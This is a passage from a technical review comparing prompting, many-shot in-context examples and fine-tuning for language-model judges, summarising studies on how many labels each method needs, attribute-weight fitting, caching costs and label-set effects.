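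Other researchers defended prompting by arguing that it generalises better to cases unlike the examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) reported in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most of this evidence came from comparing small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. Si and colleagues compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, a model one five-hundredth its size, and trained the smaller model on full datasets while GPT-3 saw a few examples. Awadalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for question answering. They also reported that larger models didn't generalise much better after fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned no model with more than 1.5 billion weights.

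Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods on the same models, seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave both methods the same 16 examples and repeated each experiment with ten different samples. In two of the tasks, MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence implies another. To test generalisation, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words. Models that treat shared words as a sign of implication make mistakes on these pairs. The table shows fine-tuning's average lead on HANS in percentage points, with negative numbers where prompting led.

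| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 30 billion | +2 | +3 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The first row, which resembles the earlier studies, supports their conclusion, but the matched rows do not. With 16 examples, the methods also performed about equally well on ordinary test cases. A second model family, Pythia, gave similar results.

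Mosbach and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion weights. That seems to depend on which saved version of each model they kept. The table uses the versions that did best on ordinary cases, and at 30 billion weights the methods nearly tie. The stronger conclusion rests on versions picked for their accuracy on the challenge set, which requires labels that a user with 16 examples doesn't have. They recognise this problem and show, with a model trained on 128 examples, that 50 challenge cases are enough to find a good version. But 50 more labels would be about three times as many as the user's original 16.

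Sixteen labels can also be too few for either method. On a third task, spotting duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer, and most prompted models did no better than that either. Fine-tuned models kept improving with up to 128 examples. Prompts could not hold that many, because 32 examples from RTE exceeded the 2,048 tokens that OPT can read. Current chat models can read hundreds of times as many tokens, so later work could test prompts with hundreds of examples.

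Ghosh and colleagues also made the comparison fairer by avoiding public datasets, which a model may have already seen in training. They invented languages made of meaningless strings, generated by a grammar, and gave 18 open models the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. Their score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a new valid string than to one made invalid by changing a single token, so guessing gives 0.5. Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 given enough strings, such as 512. Prompting usually scored lower with the same number of strings, and the gap grew as that number increased.

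Prompting worked much better for some models than for others. With up to 32 examples, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen, and three models with about 7 billion weights did almost as well with prompting as with fine-tuning. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Llama 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B. These were base models with at most 13 billion weights, and the strings were meaningless, so a chat model judging English text should get more out of a prompt. Still, the number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting probably varies as much between models as between tasks.

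### From 30 labels to 150

Bornschein and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for someone with a few dozen labels. They tested Gemma-2, an open model family from 2024, at 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. They used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that language models did poorly on in 2022. Some are puzzles, such as tracking objects as people swap them, and others are closer to judging, such as deciding which of two remarks is sarcastic. They held out 100 cases per task for testing, which usually left 150 for teaching.

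Bornschein and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by prequential evaluation, which needs no separate validation set. The model goes through the labelled examples in random order and predicts each label before the example joins its training data. After each prediction, it takes some training steps on the examples seen so far. The score for each choice of settings is the share of correct predictions. They tried three step sizes and five numbers of passes, and kept the combination with the highest score. The winning model has already trained on every label, so it is ready to use.

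Using each label first to test the model and then to train it reduces the need to choose between a decent test set and a decent training set. The resulting score is low because it includes predictions from the start of training. For the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model, it averaged 68.4%, while accuracy on the held-out cases was 72.6%. Users can rely on the score to compare settings, but it underestimates the accuracy of the finished judge.

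The study compared three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, prompting, and fine-tuning on prompts that already contained examples. For prompting, it reported the best result across 1 to 100 demonstrations, which if anything favours prompting. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the held-out cases.

| Model size and labels | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Fine-tuning on prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
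| 2 billion, 30 labels | 27.3 | 37.2 | 55.3 |
| 9 billion, 30 labels | 52.8 | 57.1 | 68.7 |
| 27 billion, 30 labels | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| 2 billion, about 150 labels | 50.7 | 37.6 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion, about 150 labels | 69.7 | 56.6 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion, about 150 labels | 72.6 | 64.2 | 81.8 |

At every model size, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning with 30 labels and less accurate with 150. Going from 30 to 150 labels raised fine-tuning's accuracy by 10 to 23 points but did not improve prompting's. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, fine-tuning overtakes prompting at about 40 labels for the largest model and 60 for the smallest. The crossover point varied more between individual tasks, and Bornschein and colleagues put the range at 10 to 100 labels.

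Even prompting's lead at 30 labels depends on the fine-tuning method. On the 9-billion-weight model, fine-tuning with 30 labels scored 52.8% when it trained every weight and 59.1% with LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers. Prompting scored 57.1%. With 150 labels, the two fine-tuning methods scored almost the same. Training every weight on 30 examples may make it too easy for the model to learn their accidental features.

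Settings also had a large effect on ordinary fine-tuning. Using one combination of settings for all 23 tasks, rather than choosing one per task, lowered its accuracy with 150 labels by 5.9 points at 27 billion weights and 9.5 points at 9 billion. The test-then-train procedure seems partly responsible, because conventional training with a single combination reached 68.1% at 9 billion weights, only 1.6 points below the tuned result. Either way, a careless training run could lower accuracy by more than the difference between fine-tuning and prompting.

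### Training on prompts that contain examples

For the last column of the table, each training record also contains several labelled cases, drawn at random from the rest of the training set and placed before the case to be judged. The loss covers all the verdicts in the record. After training, the user still puts examples in the prompt, so the penicillin question from the trivia task would still appear below other graded answers.

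With very few labels, this method does about as well as prompting, because the demonstrations already show the model what to do. With more labels, it improves the way fine-tuning does. It beat both simple methods by at least 7.7 points at every size and budget in the table, and it often beat prompting with a model three times as large. The prompts can stay short, because most of the benefit came from the first example, and using more than about five rarely helped and sometimes hurt.

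On the sarcasm task, which resembles pairwise judging, the 27-billion-weight model got 52.1% right with ordinary fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 83.1% with examples in the training prompts. Both figures are averages over its test-then-train predictions on 78 labels. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues found that their small models learned more from a handful of labels when training started from what a prompt had already achieved.

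The method also needed less tuning. Using a single combination of settings for all tasks lowered its score by at most 2.7 points. Bornschein and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen-3 models. In the example they report, a model with 1.7 billion weights using the method reached 58% on judging whether statements about sport were plausible, while a prompted model with 30 billion stayed around 47%. This is weak evidence because the answers are yes or no, so the larger model did no better than chance.

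How to choose the examples for the training prompts is less settled. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested four open models on translation, turning questions into database queries, and parsing sentences. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little when later prompts included examples closely related to the case at hand. Models trained with similar examples did worse when the prompt had no closely related examples, and they were more likely to copy a label from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. None of these tasks is judging, but copying the verdict of the most similar example would be a serious failure in a judge, particularly when two answers differ by one decisive word.

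### When both methods nearly tie

Bornschein and colleagues also tested 11 text-classification tasks, such as separating subjective from objective sentences. These look more like the work people give to judges, and most had only 50 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 2.8 points at 2 billion weights, trailed it by 81.2% to 82.1% at 9 billion, and scored 82.6% to prompting's 82.5% at 27 billion. Each score comes from about 550 test predictions, so differences of under 3 points mean little. Fine-tuning on prompts with examples again did best, with 84.3% at 2 billion weights, 85.1% at 9 billion and 86.4% at 27 billion.

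Prompting made better use of its examples here, often improving as more were added, up to 10 to 20. The models could presumably already do most of these tasks and needed to learn only where the boundaries lay, whereas on BIG-Bench Hard they often had to learn how to solve the problem.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) found an even earlier plateau for language-model judges. It measures whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator, and it varied the number of examples in the prompt from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases, the results changed little after three to five examples. Exceptions included two Gemini models that kept improving up to fifteen examples on one dataset. Someone with sixty labels may therefore get most of the benefit of prompting from the first five and can use the rest for testing.

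Bornschein and colleagues' main experiments are limited evidence about chat models because the prompts had no general instructions. Some tasks repeated the question and the answer options in every case, but nothing else explained what to do or how to reply. This puts ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage when labels are few, because its test prompts have no demonstrations to make up for the missing instructions. On a two-option task about the order of adjectives, for example, the smallest model got 1.4% right during ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% with examples in its prompts. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so the model was almost certainly answering in the wrong form.

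An instruction would have prevented much of that without using any labels. Bornschein and colleagues added one on a single task, the route puzzle with "yes" and "no" swapped, telling the model that all the answers were reversed. Accuracy rose considerably for both kinds of fine-tuning. Most users of a chat model would routinely write such an instruction. It would raise the starting point of every method and might reduce the number of labels fine-tuning needs to catch up with prompting.

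### Preferences need more labels

In all these tasks the labels have an agreed meaning, and there is usually a right answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two responses, often when both are acceptable. Its 50,013 pairs come from 17 public sources. Most sources record human preferences, two record the preferences of other models, and six are benchmarks with right answers.

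Four chat models were fine-tuned with LoRA separately for each source, using either 256 labels per source (4,352 in total) or all 35,156 available labels (a median of 2,131 per source). The table gives each judge's accuracy on 11,765 held-out pairs before adaptation and the change in percentage points afterward. The columns on attribute weights and rubrics cover two other ways of using the labels.

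| Judge | Before | LoRA, 256 labels | LoRA, all labels | Attribute weights, 256 labels | Attribute weights, all labels | Six-criterion rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | +1.9 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | −0.3 | +6.8 | +4.1 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | +0.2 | +4.9 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | −2.1 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +5.1 | +1.2 |

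Fine-tuning on 256 labels per source barely helped. One judge improved by about two points, another lost as much, and the other two hardly changed. Cao and colleagues ran each condition only once, so even the two-point changes could be due to chance in training. Fine-tuning on all the labels improved every judge, though Llama 4 Scout gained little.

Part of the largest gain may come from learning to give a readable verdict rather than learning preferences. Before adaptation, Qwen3.5-4B matched the reference label on only 33.7% of the pairs of summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The program counted any verdict it couldn't read as an error, so this judge probably often failed to give a clear A or B. Fine-tuning can fix that without teaching the judge anything about good summaries, and a better prompt could too.

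### Fitting weights to a judge's own observations

Cao and colleagues' main proposal is another use for the labels, in which the model neither trains on them nor reads them. They first ask the judge to compare the two responses on 87 separate attributes, such as factual accuracy, specificity and warmth. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the responses in both orders. If it names response A both times, the attribute scores +1. If it names B both times, the score is −1, and an inconsistent or unclear result scores 0. A logistic regression then learns from the labels how much each attribute should count:

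log-odds of preferring A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Each d is the score on one attribute, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. One case in the analysis compares two answers, A and B, to a request for a home workout. All 19 judges found B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found A more insightful, but 8 preferred A overall and 11 preferred B. Suppose a user's labels give specificity a weight of 0.9 and insight a weight of 0.4, and nothing else differs. The log-odds of A are 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so A has a probability of 38% and the judge picks B. For a user with the weights swapped, the judge would pick A from the same observations.

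Such disagreements were typical. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 86% of the attributes for which both gave consistent answers. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64%). Much of what an experienced judge can learn from preference labels is therefore how to weigh attributes it already detects, and 88 numbers can represent a good deal of that weighting.

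This is why the method does well with few labels. With 256 labels per source, it beat LoRA on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. On three of them, it beat LoRA's 256-label result with only 32 labels. However, two of the four judges did slightly worse with 32 labels than with no adaptation. In a separate test with nine judges and three sources, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels.

With all the labels, LoRA overtook the attribute weights on the three Qwen judges by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A trained model can express a rule that a fixed set of weights can't, such as "prefer detail in technical answers but brevity in small talk". On Llama 4 Scout, the attribute weights stayed ahead by 3.6 points, so the LoRA run had failed to extract some of the information in the labels.

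Fitting the weights raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0% across all 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested. The average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0 without one source that inflates it. That source always pairs a plain right answer with an elaborate wrong one, so a judge could score about 96% on it by picking the shorter response, and the average gain there was 29 points. The method also needs fewer labels but more computation, since it takes 174 attribute comparisons to judge each new pair.

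The rubric prompt listed the six attributes with the largest weights for each judge and source as criteria. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points, more than LoRA did with 256 labels, but the comparison was unequal because choosing the criteria required all the labels. LoRA trained on all the labels did better than the rubric on every judge. Refitting the weights for the same six attributes did better than the rubric on three judges and matched it on the fourth, probably because a list of criteria doesn't specify which matters more when they conflict.

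None of the conditions in *JudgeProfile* puts labelled pairs in the prompt, so it cannot show whether 256 labels, or five of them, would have helped more there. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) partly answers this. It used 20 to 320 human labels to fit small statistical models that correct a judge's ratings, and these consistently improved on the raw ratings in accuracy and calibration. Putting examples in the judge's prompt performed poorly by comparison. Two studies thus support correcting a judge from outside at label budgets where fine-tuning is unreliable.

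### Why the two thresholds differ

Fine-tuning overtook prompting with examples before 100 labels in Bornschein and colleagues' experiments. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, it took somewhere between 256 and about 2,000 labels per source, or many thousands in total, for fine-tuning to clearly improve on a chat model with no examples and overtake the attribute weights on most judges. The numbers differ partly because the baselines do. Had Cao and colleagues included a few-shot prompt that did no better than the chat model with no examples, fine-tuning would have overtaken it sooner than it overtook the attribute weights.

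The models also differed in what they could do at the start. Gemma had no instructions, so some of its first labels taught it the form of the answer, which is quick to learn and raises accuracy a lot. Most of Cao and colleagues' judges could already give a verdict in the right form, so they had only the harder part of the task left to learn.

Labels also teach more when they have a right answer. In an extreme case from Bornschein and colleagues, the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and reports a running count as even or odd, so every label follows an exact rule. A 27-billion-weight model learned the rule perfectly when fine-tuned on about 100 examples, or about 30 when the training prompts also contained examples. Prompting the same model with 300 examples barely reached 2% accuracy. Preference labels follow no such rule. When seven people compared responses in 23 of Cao and colleagues'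 cases, they agreed with one another on 62% of their overall choices, though nearly all of these cases were chosen because models disagreed on them.

A rough calculation shows how many more labels a user might need when some are wrong. Suppose each label follows the standard with probability p and contradicts it otherwise. The contradictory labels cancel some of the others, so the combined effect of n labels in the right direction is proportional to n(2p − 1). The accidental effects of individual examples grow only with √n. To keep the same ratio between the two, a user needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels as with perfect ones. That is 1.2 times as many at p = 0.95 and 6.25 times as many at p = 0.7. Real training is messier, but about 600 labels at p = 0.7 could plausibly match 100 clean ones. Preference data may well be that noisy, since the four judges still disagreed with 24% to 32%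 of the held-out labels after training on all the training data.

The gap is wider because chatbot conversations vary more than the cases in a BIG-Bench Hard task. Those cases often follow a template, so 150 of them can cover most of what the test will contain. A source of chatbot conversations may include arithmetic, jokes and medical questions, so 256 pairs would include only a few of each.

Some of the difference could still be due to tuning. Bornschein and colleagues searched 15 combinations of settings for every task and averaged over five runs, and they found that a poor combination can lower scores by up to 9.5 points. Cao and colleagues report a single run for each judge and budget. A better step size could plausibly recover a two-point loss on 256 labels.

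## Hundreds of examples in the prompt, and the cost of each method

Mosbach and colleagues could not test many-shot prompting, because their models' context windows (the most text a model can read at once) were too small. By 2024, some models had windows of 128,000 tokens and others a million or more, enough for hundreds or thousands of labelled examples.

Two studies from 2024 provided early evidence for many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found that performance generally improved. Bertsch and colleagues studied classification and found that the order of the examples, which can greatly affect results in a short prompt, has little effect in a long one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* that many-shot prompting in these studies performed about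 as well as fine-tuning and sometimes better.

### Which tasks gain from more examples

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 chat models on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily as they added examples. One likely reason is that some tasks have too many labels for a short prompt to show them all. One dataset, for example, sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 categories. Summarising improved more slowly. Translation hardly improved, and mathematics improved only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong.

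To see how the models used the examples, Zou and colleagues removed the 10% most similar to the case being tested and, separately, the 10% least similar. Their "sample learning ratio" is the score without the least similar examples divided by the score without the most similar ones. If a model scores 72% and 60% respectively, the ratio is 1.2, which means the similar examples helped more. The ratio was high on every classification task they measured. It stayed high when they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so the drop in score did not come only from losing the label words.

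Zou and colleagues call tasks with a high ratio "similar-sample learning" and the others "all-sample learning". The table gives average scores for two of the models as the prompt grew.

| Model and kind of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B, similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B, all-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
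| Llama 3.1 70B, all-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |

Llama's collapse at 128,000 tokens came partly from its reasoning getting stuck in loops. Newer models may handle prompts of this length better, but fitting the examples in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model can use them.

A ratio near 1 on the "all-sample learning" tasks could mean that they need every example, as the name implies, or that the examples make no difference. The flat scores suggest that the examples often make no difference. Zou and colleagues also found that on some of these tasks, new examples helped little more than repeats of old ones.

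Judging could fall into either group. In one of the all-sample tasks, the model identifies the kind of error in a translation, which is close to judging. The classification tasks mostly sort short texts by subject, and Zou and colleagues excluded their one emotion dataset from the ratio analysis because its labels are subjective. The steep gains on classification are therefore weak evidence about a judge that applies a standard.

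### Choosing examples by similarity

If a few similar examples provide most of the benefit, the user can leave out the rest. In a method called retrieval, a program searches the labelled examples for the ones closest to each new case and puts only those in the prompt. It may measure similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, as the search formula BM25 does. It may also compare embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent each text's meaning. On two request-sorting tasks, Zou and colleagues found that the closest 10% of examples did almost as well as the full set, particularly in long prompts.

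Two cases can share a subject without raising the same issue, which makes it hard to choose examples for a judge. The closest match to the penicillin question might be another question about medicine, even though the judge needs an example about surnames. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), retrieving similar graded essays often misled the models, pulling their grades towards those of the last essays in the prompt. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

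Closely matched examples did help in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where judges checked AI agents' responses for leaks of private information. As the judges saw more human annotations of other responses to the same prompt, their average agreement with the researchers' own careful labels on leaks rose from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.59, though the test covered only 60 responses. These examples shared the exact situation being judged, which a search for similar wording can't guarantee.

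The choice of examples also matters less as the prompt grows. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that random examples usually did as well as carefully selected ones in many-shot prompts. Golchin, Chen and colleagues explain in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) that the most similar examples go in first, so each additional example is less similar and adds less.

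### Many-shot prompts for a judge

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested long prompts on a judge, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated Llama 3 70B's answers to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10 and gave a reason for each rating. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o changed nearly half of its ratings when it rated the whole test set a second time.

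Song and colleagues then tested prompts with up to 512 examples on the first 200 test problems. In one type of prompt, each example had a question, an answer, a rating and a written reason. GPT-4o had produced these ratings and reasons itself, without demonstrations. The other type listed only questions and answers, followed by four complete demonstrations.

Repeated ratings became more consistent as the number of complete demonstrations increased, but the improvement stopped at 256 to 512. Adding unrated examples made almost no difference. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to the written reasons, but the unrated examples lacked both reasons and verdicts. Isolating the effect of the reasons would require a third type of prompt, with ratings but no reasons.

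To measure quality, they asked GPT-4o to choose between an evaluation written with demonstrations and one written without. They swapped the order of the two evaluations and their identifying letters, because GPT-4o had shown a bias towards certain letters. Evaluations written with demonstrations won more often as the number of demonstrations grew, and quality was still rising at 256 and 512.

Neither result shows that the ratings became more accurate. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would be perfectly consistent, and hundreds of GPT-4o's own ratings may only have shown it which numbers it usually gives. GPT-4o was the only judge of quality, and the experiment used no human labels. Song and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o rated wrong answers to the mathematics problems lower than right ones.

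A model's own labels can still be useful in a prompt. In *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (2026), a simple method using them outperformed prompts with the true labels. But they can't teach a judge where its user disagrees with it.

Newer tests with human labels have been less encouraging, although they used shorter prompts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* gave GPT-4o mini up to 80 human-labelled examples and found only slight gains. *AltRA-Test* included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, but used at most 15 examples. A judge passes this test if replacing one of three human labels with the judge's own increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. Of 201 judge-dataset pairings, 37.3% passed with no examples and 35.3% with a few. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, up from 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17,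 down from 7. These tests don't show how several hundred human labels would affect a current judge.

Demonstrations without reasons may also harm models that reason before they answer. In *MedUPS* (2026), a paper on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, five examples that gave only the diagnosis lowered the accuracy of every open model. Accuracy fell most in the models that otherwise reasoned longest, probably because the examples led them to give short answers. Examples that give only a verdict could have the same effect on a model used as a judge.

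### Long prompts compared with fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues compared many-shot prompting with LoRA on the same labels, using five datasets of questions and requests labeled by category. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent. The results in the middle two columns are based on the same 2,400 to 3,450 examples, and those in the last column are based on each dataset's full training set of 5,000 to 20,000.

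| Dataset | Categories | Examples in prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, broad types | 6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Questions, detailed types | 50 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Everyday requests | 68 | 89 | 82 | 87 |
| Banking requests | 77 | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Requests in several fields | 151 | 92 | 74 | 89 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on four datasets with thousands of labels, whereas in Bornschein and colleagues' main experiments it fell behind before 100 labels. The number of categories probably explains much of the difference. The two methods tied with six categories, but prompting led by 18 points with 151, where each category had only about 20 examples. These are also tasks on which a model can do well by finding a similar example in its prompt.

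The set-up may have widened the gap. The fine-tuned models chose a category through a newly added output layer, which had to learn every category from scratch, while the prompted models could use the meaning of the category names. A judge that accepts or rejects answers has only two labels, both with familiar meanings, so its task is closer to the six-category one, where the two methods tied.

### The cost of a verdict

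Suppose a user has 200 labelled examples of 400 tokens each. Putting them all in the prompt adds 80,000 tokens to every verdict. Fine-tuning with three passes over the same examples processes 240,000 tokens once. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate gradients. It therefore costs as much as reading 720,000 tokens:

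720,000 / 80,000 = 9

The two methods have cost the same in total after nine verdicts, and the fine-tuned judge is cheaper from then on. The tokens in the case don't affect this break-even point, because both judges read them.

The break-even point depends on how many training passes and prompt examples are needed. Xiao and colleagues needed about 30 passes for good accuracy, which would raise it to 90 verdicts. Trying 15 combinations of settings with three passes each would raise it to 135. The calculation also assumes that the judge needs all 200 examples in its prompt. If five work as well, as the early plateau in *AltRA-Test* suggests they often would, the prompt adds only 2,000 tokens and the break-even point rises to 360 verdicts.

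Caching affects the cost much more. As a model processes a prompt, it computes key and value vectors for every token in each layer, and the server can store them. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored vectors and processes only the remaining text. For the demonstrations to be reused, they must come before the case and stay in the same order.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) estimates how much computation caching saves for Llama 3.1 8B with eight long demonstrations, about 1,500 tokens in all. Each query took 29,350 billion arithmetic operations without caching, 3,340 billion with caching, and 3,180 billion with no demonstrations. Caching therefore removed more than 99% of the computation that the demonstrations added.

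Providers may pass on only part of the saving. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) lists cached tokens at half the normal price on GPT-4o mini and a quarter on Gemini 2 Flash. The next table applies these discounts to the 200 examples, with the first verdict at full price. Its last row instead uses the share of computation left after caching in the Llama estimate, about 0.6%, and assumes this share would be the same for a much longer prompt.

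| Cost of a cached token, relative to an uncached one | Cost of demonstrations per later verdict, in full-price tokens | Verdicts before training pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 80,000 | 9 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 17 |
| 25% | 20,000 | 33 |
| 0.6% | about 490 | about 1,300 |

A cached prompt still slows the judge down, because every token the judge writes attends to all the stored ones. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), 150 cached examples on GPT-4.1 were still slower and more expensive than eight examples. The delay depends on the model's design. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B with 30,000 tokens of cached examples took about four times as long per request as its fine-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B took only 1.3 times as long with 90,000 tokens, largely because its attention layers store fewer vectors.

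### Making long prompts cheaper

Retrieval conflicts with caching because it changes the start of the prompt for every case. Golchin and colleagues propose a compromise: a large, fixed block of cached examples, followed by the 20 examples most similar to the case. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, this matched or beat choosing every example by similarity, at as little as a tenth of the estimated cost. If a handful of examples is enough, retrieval alone is cheaper. Five new examples of 400 tokens each add 2,000 tokens at full price, while a cached block of 200 such examples, at a quarter of the price, costs as much as 20,000 full-price tokens.

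Xiao and colleagues combine retrieval and caching in another way. They divide the examples into blocks of 50. When the model first reads the examples, each token can attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the very first block, which saves computation. For each new case, BM25 selects the most relevant 30% of the examples, in whole blocks, and the model attends only to the stored vectors for those blocks. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for the full prompt, and took about 15% longer per request than the fine-tuned model.

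Xiao and colleagues measured less total time for this method than for fine-tuning, even after 100,000 requests. The earlier estimate of nine verdicts was much lower because it assumed three training passes and a judge that reread every example for each verdict. Xiao and colleagues trained for about 30 passes and reused stored vectors, so training took far more computation and saved much less on each verdict.

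Compression instead shortens the examples. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduces MemCom, in which one copy of the model reads the examples and a second copy condenses them at every layer into a smaller set of vectors. The model that gives the answers keeps its original weights and attends to those vectors instead of the examples. With Mistral 7B, MemCom reduced about 6,000 tokens to 768. Accuracy typically fell by less than 10%, while the alternatives often lost 20% to 30% at high compression.

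Including fewer examples instead of compressing them worked surprisingly well, and at high compression it beat an earlier compression method. MemCom's compressor needed about 80 billion tokens of training in each of two phases, although most of the benefit came from the first. A provider could spread the cost of that training over many customers, but it makes no sense for one user with 200 labels. The prompts in these tests were also far shorter than 80,000 tokens.

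*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* condenses the examples into a short written summary. On a logic task, GPT-4.1 performed as strongly with the summary as with 150 examples, at about the cost of eight examples. Users can also read and correct the lessons drawn from the examples, which they can't do with MemCom's vectors.

### Hosting, retraining and changing the standard

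Reading the 720,000 tokens in the worked example costs 11 cents at $0.15 per million tokens, the GPT-4o mini price in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance*. The working time spent preparing the training file, running the training and checking the result costs far more.

Hosting can also cost more than training. Suppose a server for the fine-tuned judge costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, regardless of use. At the same token price, 200 demonstrations add 1.2 cents to each verdict, or 0.6 cents when cached at half price. The server breaks even with the uncached prompt at 4,000 verdicts a day and with the cached one at 8,000. The user avoids this fixed cost if a provider hosts fine-tuned models and charges by the token.

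Users who run their own server pay for it with either method, but cached prompts take up much more of its memory than LoRA matrices do. Xiao and colleagues put the cached vectors for Llama 3.1 8B at 0.125 megabytes per token, so 80,000 tokens fill about 10 gigabytes. Their LoRA matrices take up 0.01 gigabytes. A company with a hundred different standards would need about 1 gigabyte for the LoRA matrices and 1,000 gigabytes for the caches, unless it recomputed each cache when needed.

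A prompted judge is easier to update when the standard changes. If the quiz organiser decides that surnames are enough, relabelling the affected demonstrations changes the judge from the next verdict onward, though the model must process the prompt again. A fine-tuned judge needs the same new labels and another training run, so the break-even point applies to each version of the standard. With caching at a quarter of the price, retraining pays for itself only if the judge gives at least 33 verdicts before the next change. Either judge also needs a new test on held-out labels, which can easily cost more than the computation.

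LoRA matrices work only with the model they were trained on, so replacing the model means training again. With in-context examples, the user can copy the demonstrations into the new model's prompt and test it the same day. Bornschein and colleagues' combined method requires both training and demonstrations in the prompt, but it needs only about five demonstrations.

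## Label sets: number, names, order and balance

The number of examples a judge needs in its prompt, and so the prompt's cost, depends partly on its label set. A few hundred tokens can hold several examples each of "accept" and "reject", but not an example of every label in a task with 77 or 151 labels.

### Number of labels

BANKING77 is a collection of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, such as "change_pin" and "request_refund". CLINC150 has requests in 150 categories. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) lists 151 because it includes an out-of-scope category for requests that fit none of the others. Khatri and colleagues found that examples average 27 tokens in BANKING77 and 20 in CLINC150, using Mistral 7B's tokenizer. One example of every label therefore takes about 2,100 tokens for BANKING77 and 3,000 for CLINC150.

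Khatri and colleagues built each prompt by adding one random example of each label in turn until they ran out of room. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy, in percent, with 6,000 tokens of examples and with about 768. The number of examples per label is an estimate based on the average example lengths.

| Dataset | Labels | Examples per label, long prompt | Accuracy | Examples per label, short prompt | Accuracy |
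|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, broad types | 6 | 49 | 86.6 | 6 | 82.9 |
| Questions, detailed types | 47 | 6 | 82.7 | 0.8 | 68.6 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 3 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 2 | 87.1 | 0.25 | 69.8 |

The shorter prompt scored less than 4 points lower with six labels, but 29 points lower on BANKING77. The number of labels isn't the only cause, because the drop was only 17 points on CLINC150, which has about twice as many labels as BANKING77. BANKING77's categories all concern one bank's services, so they are probably harder to tell apart without examples.

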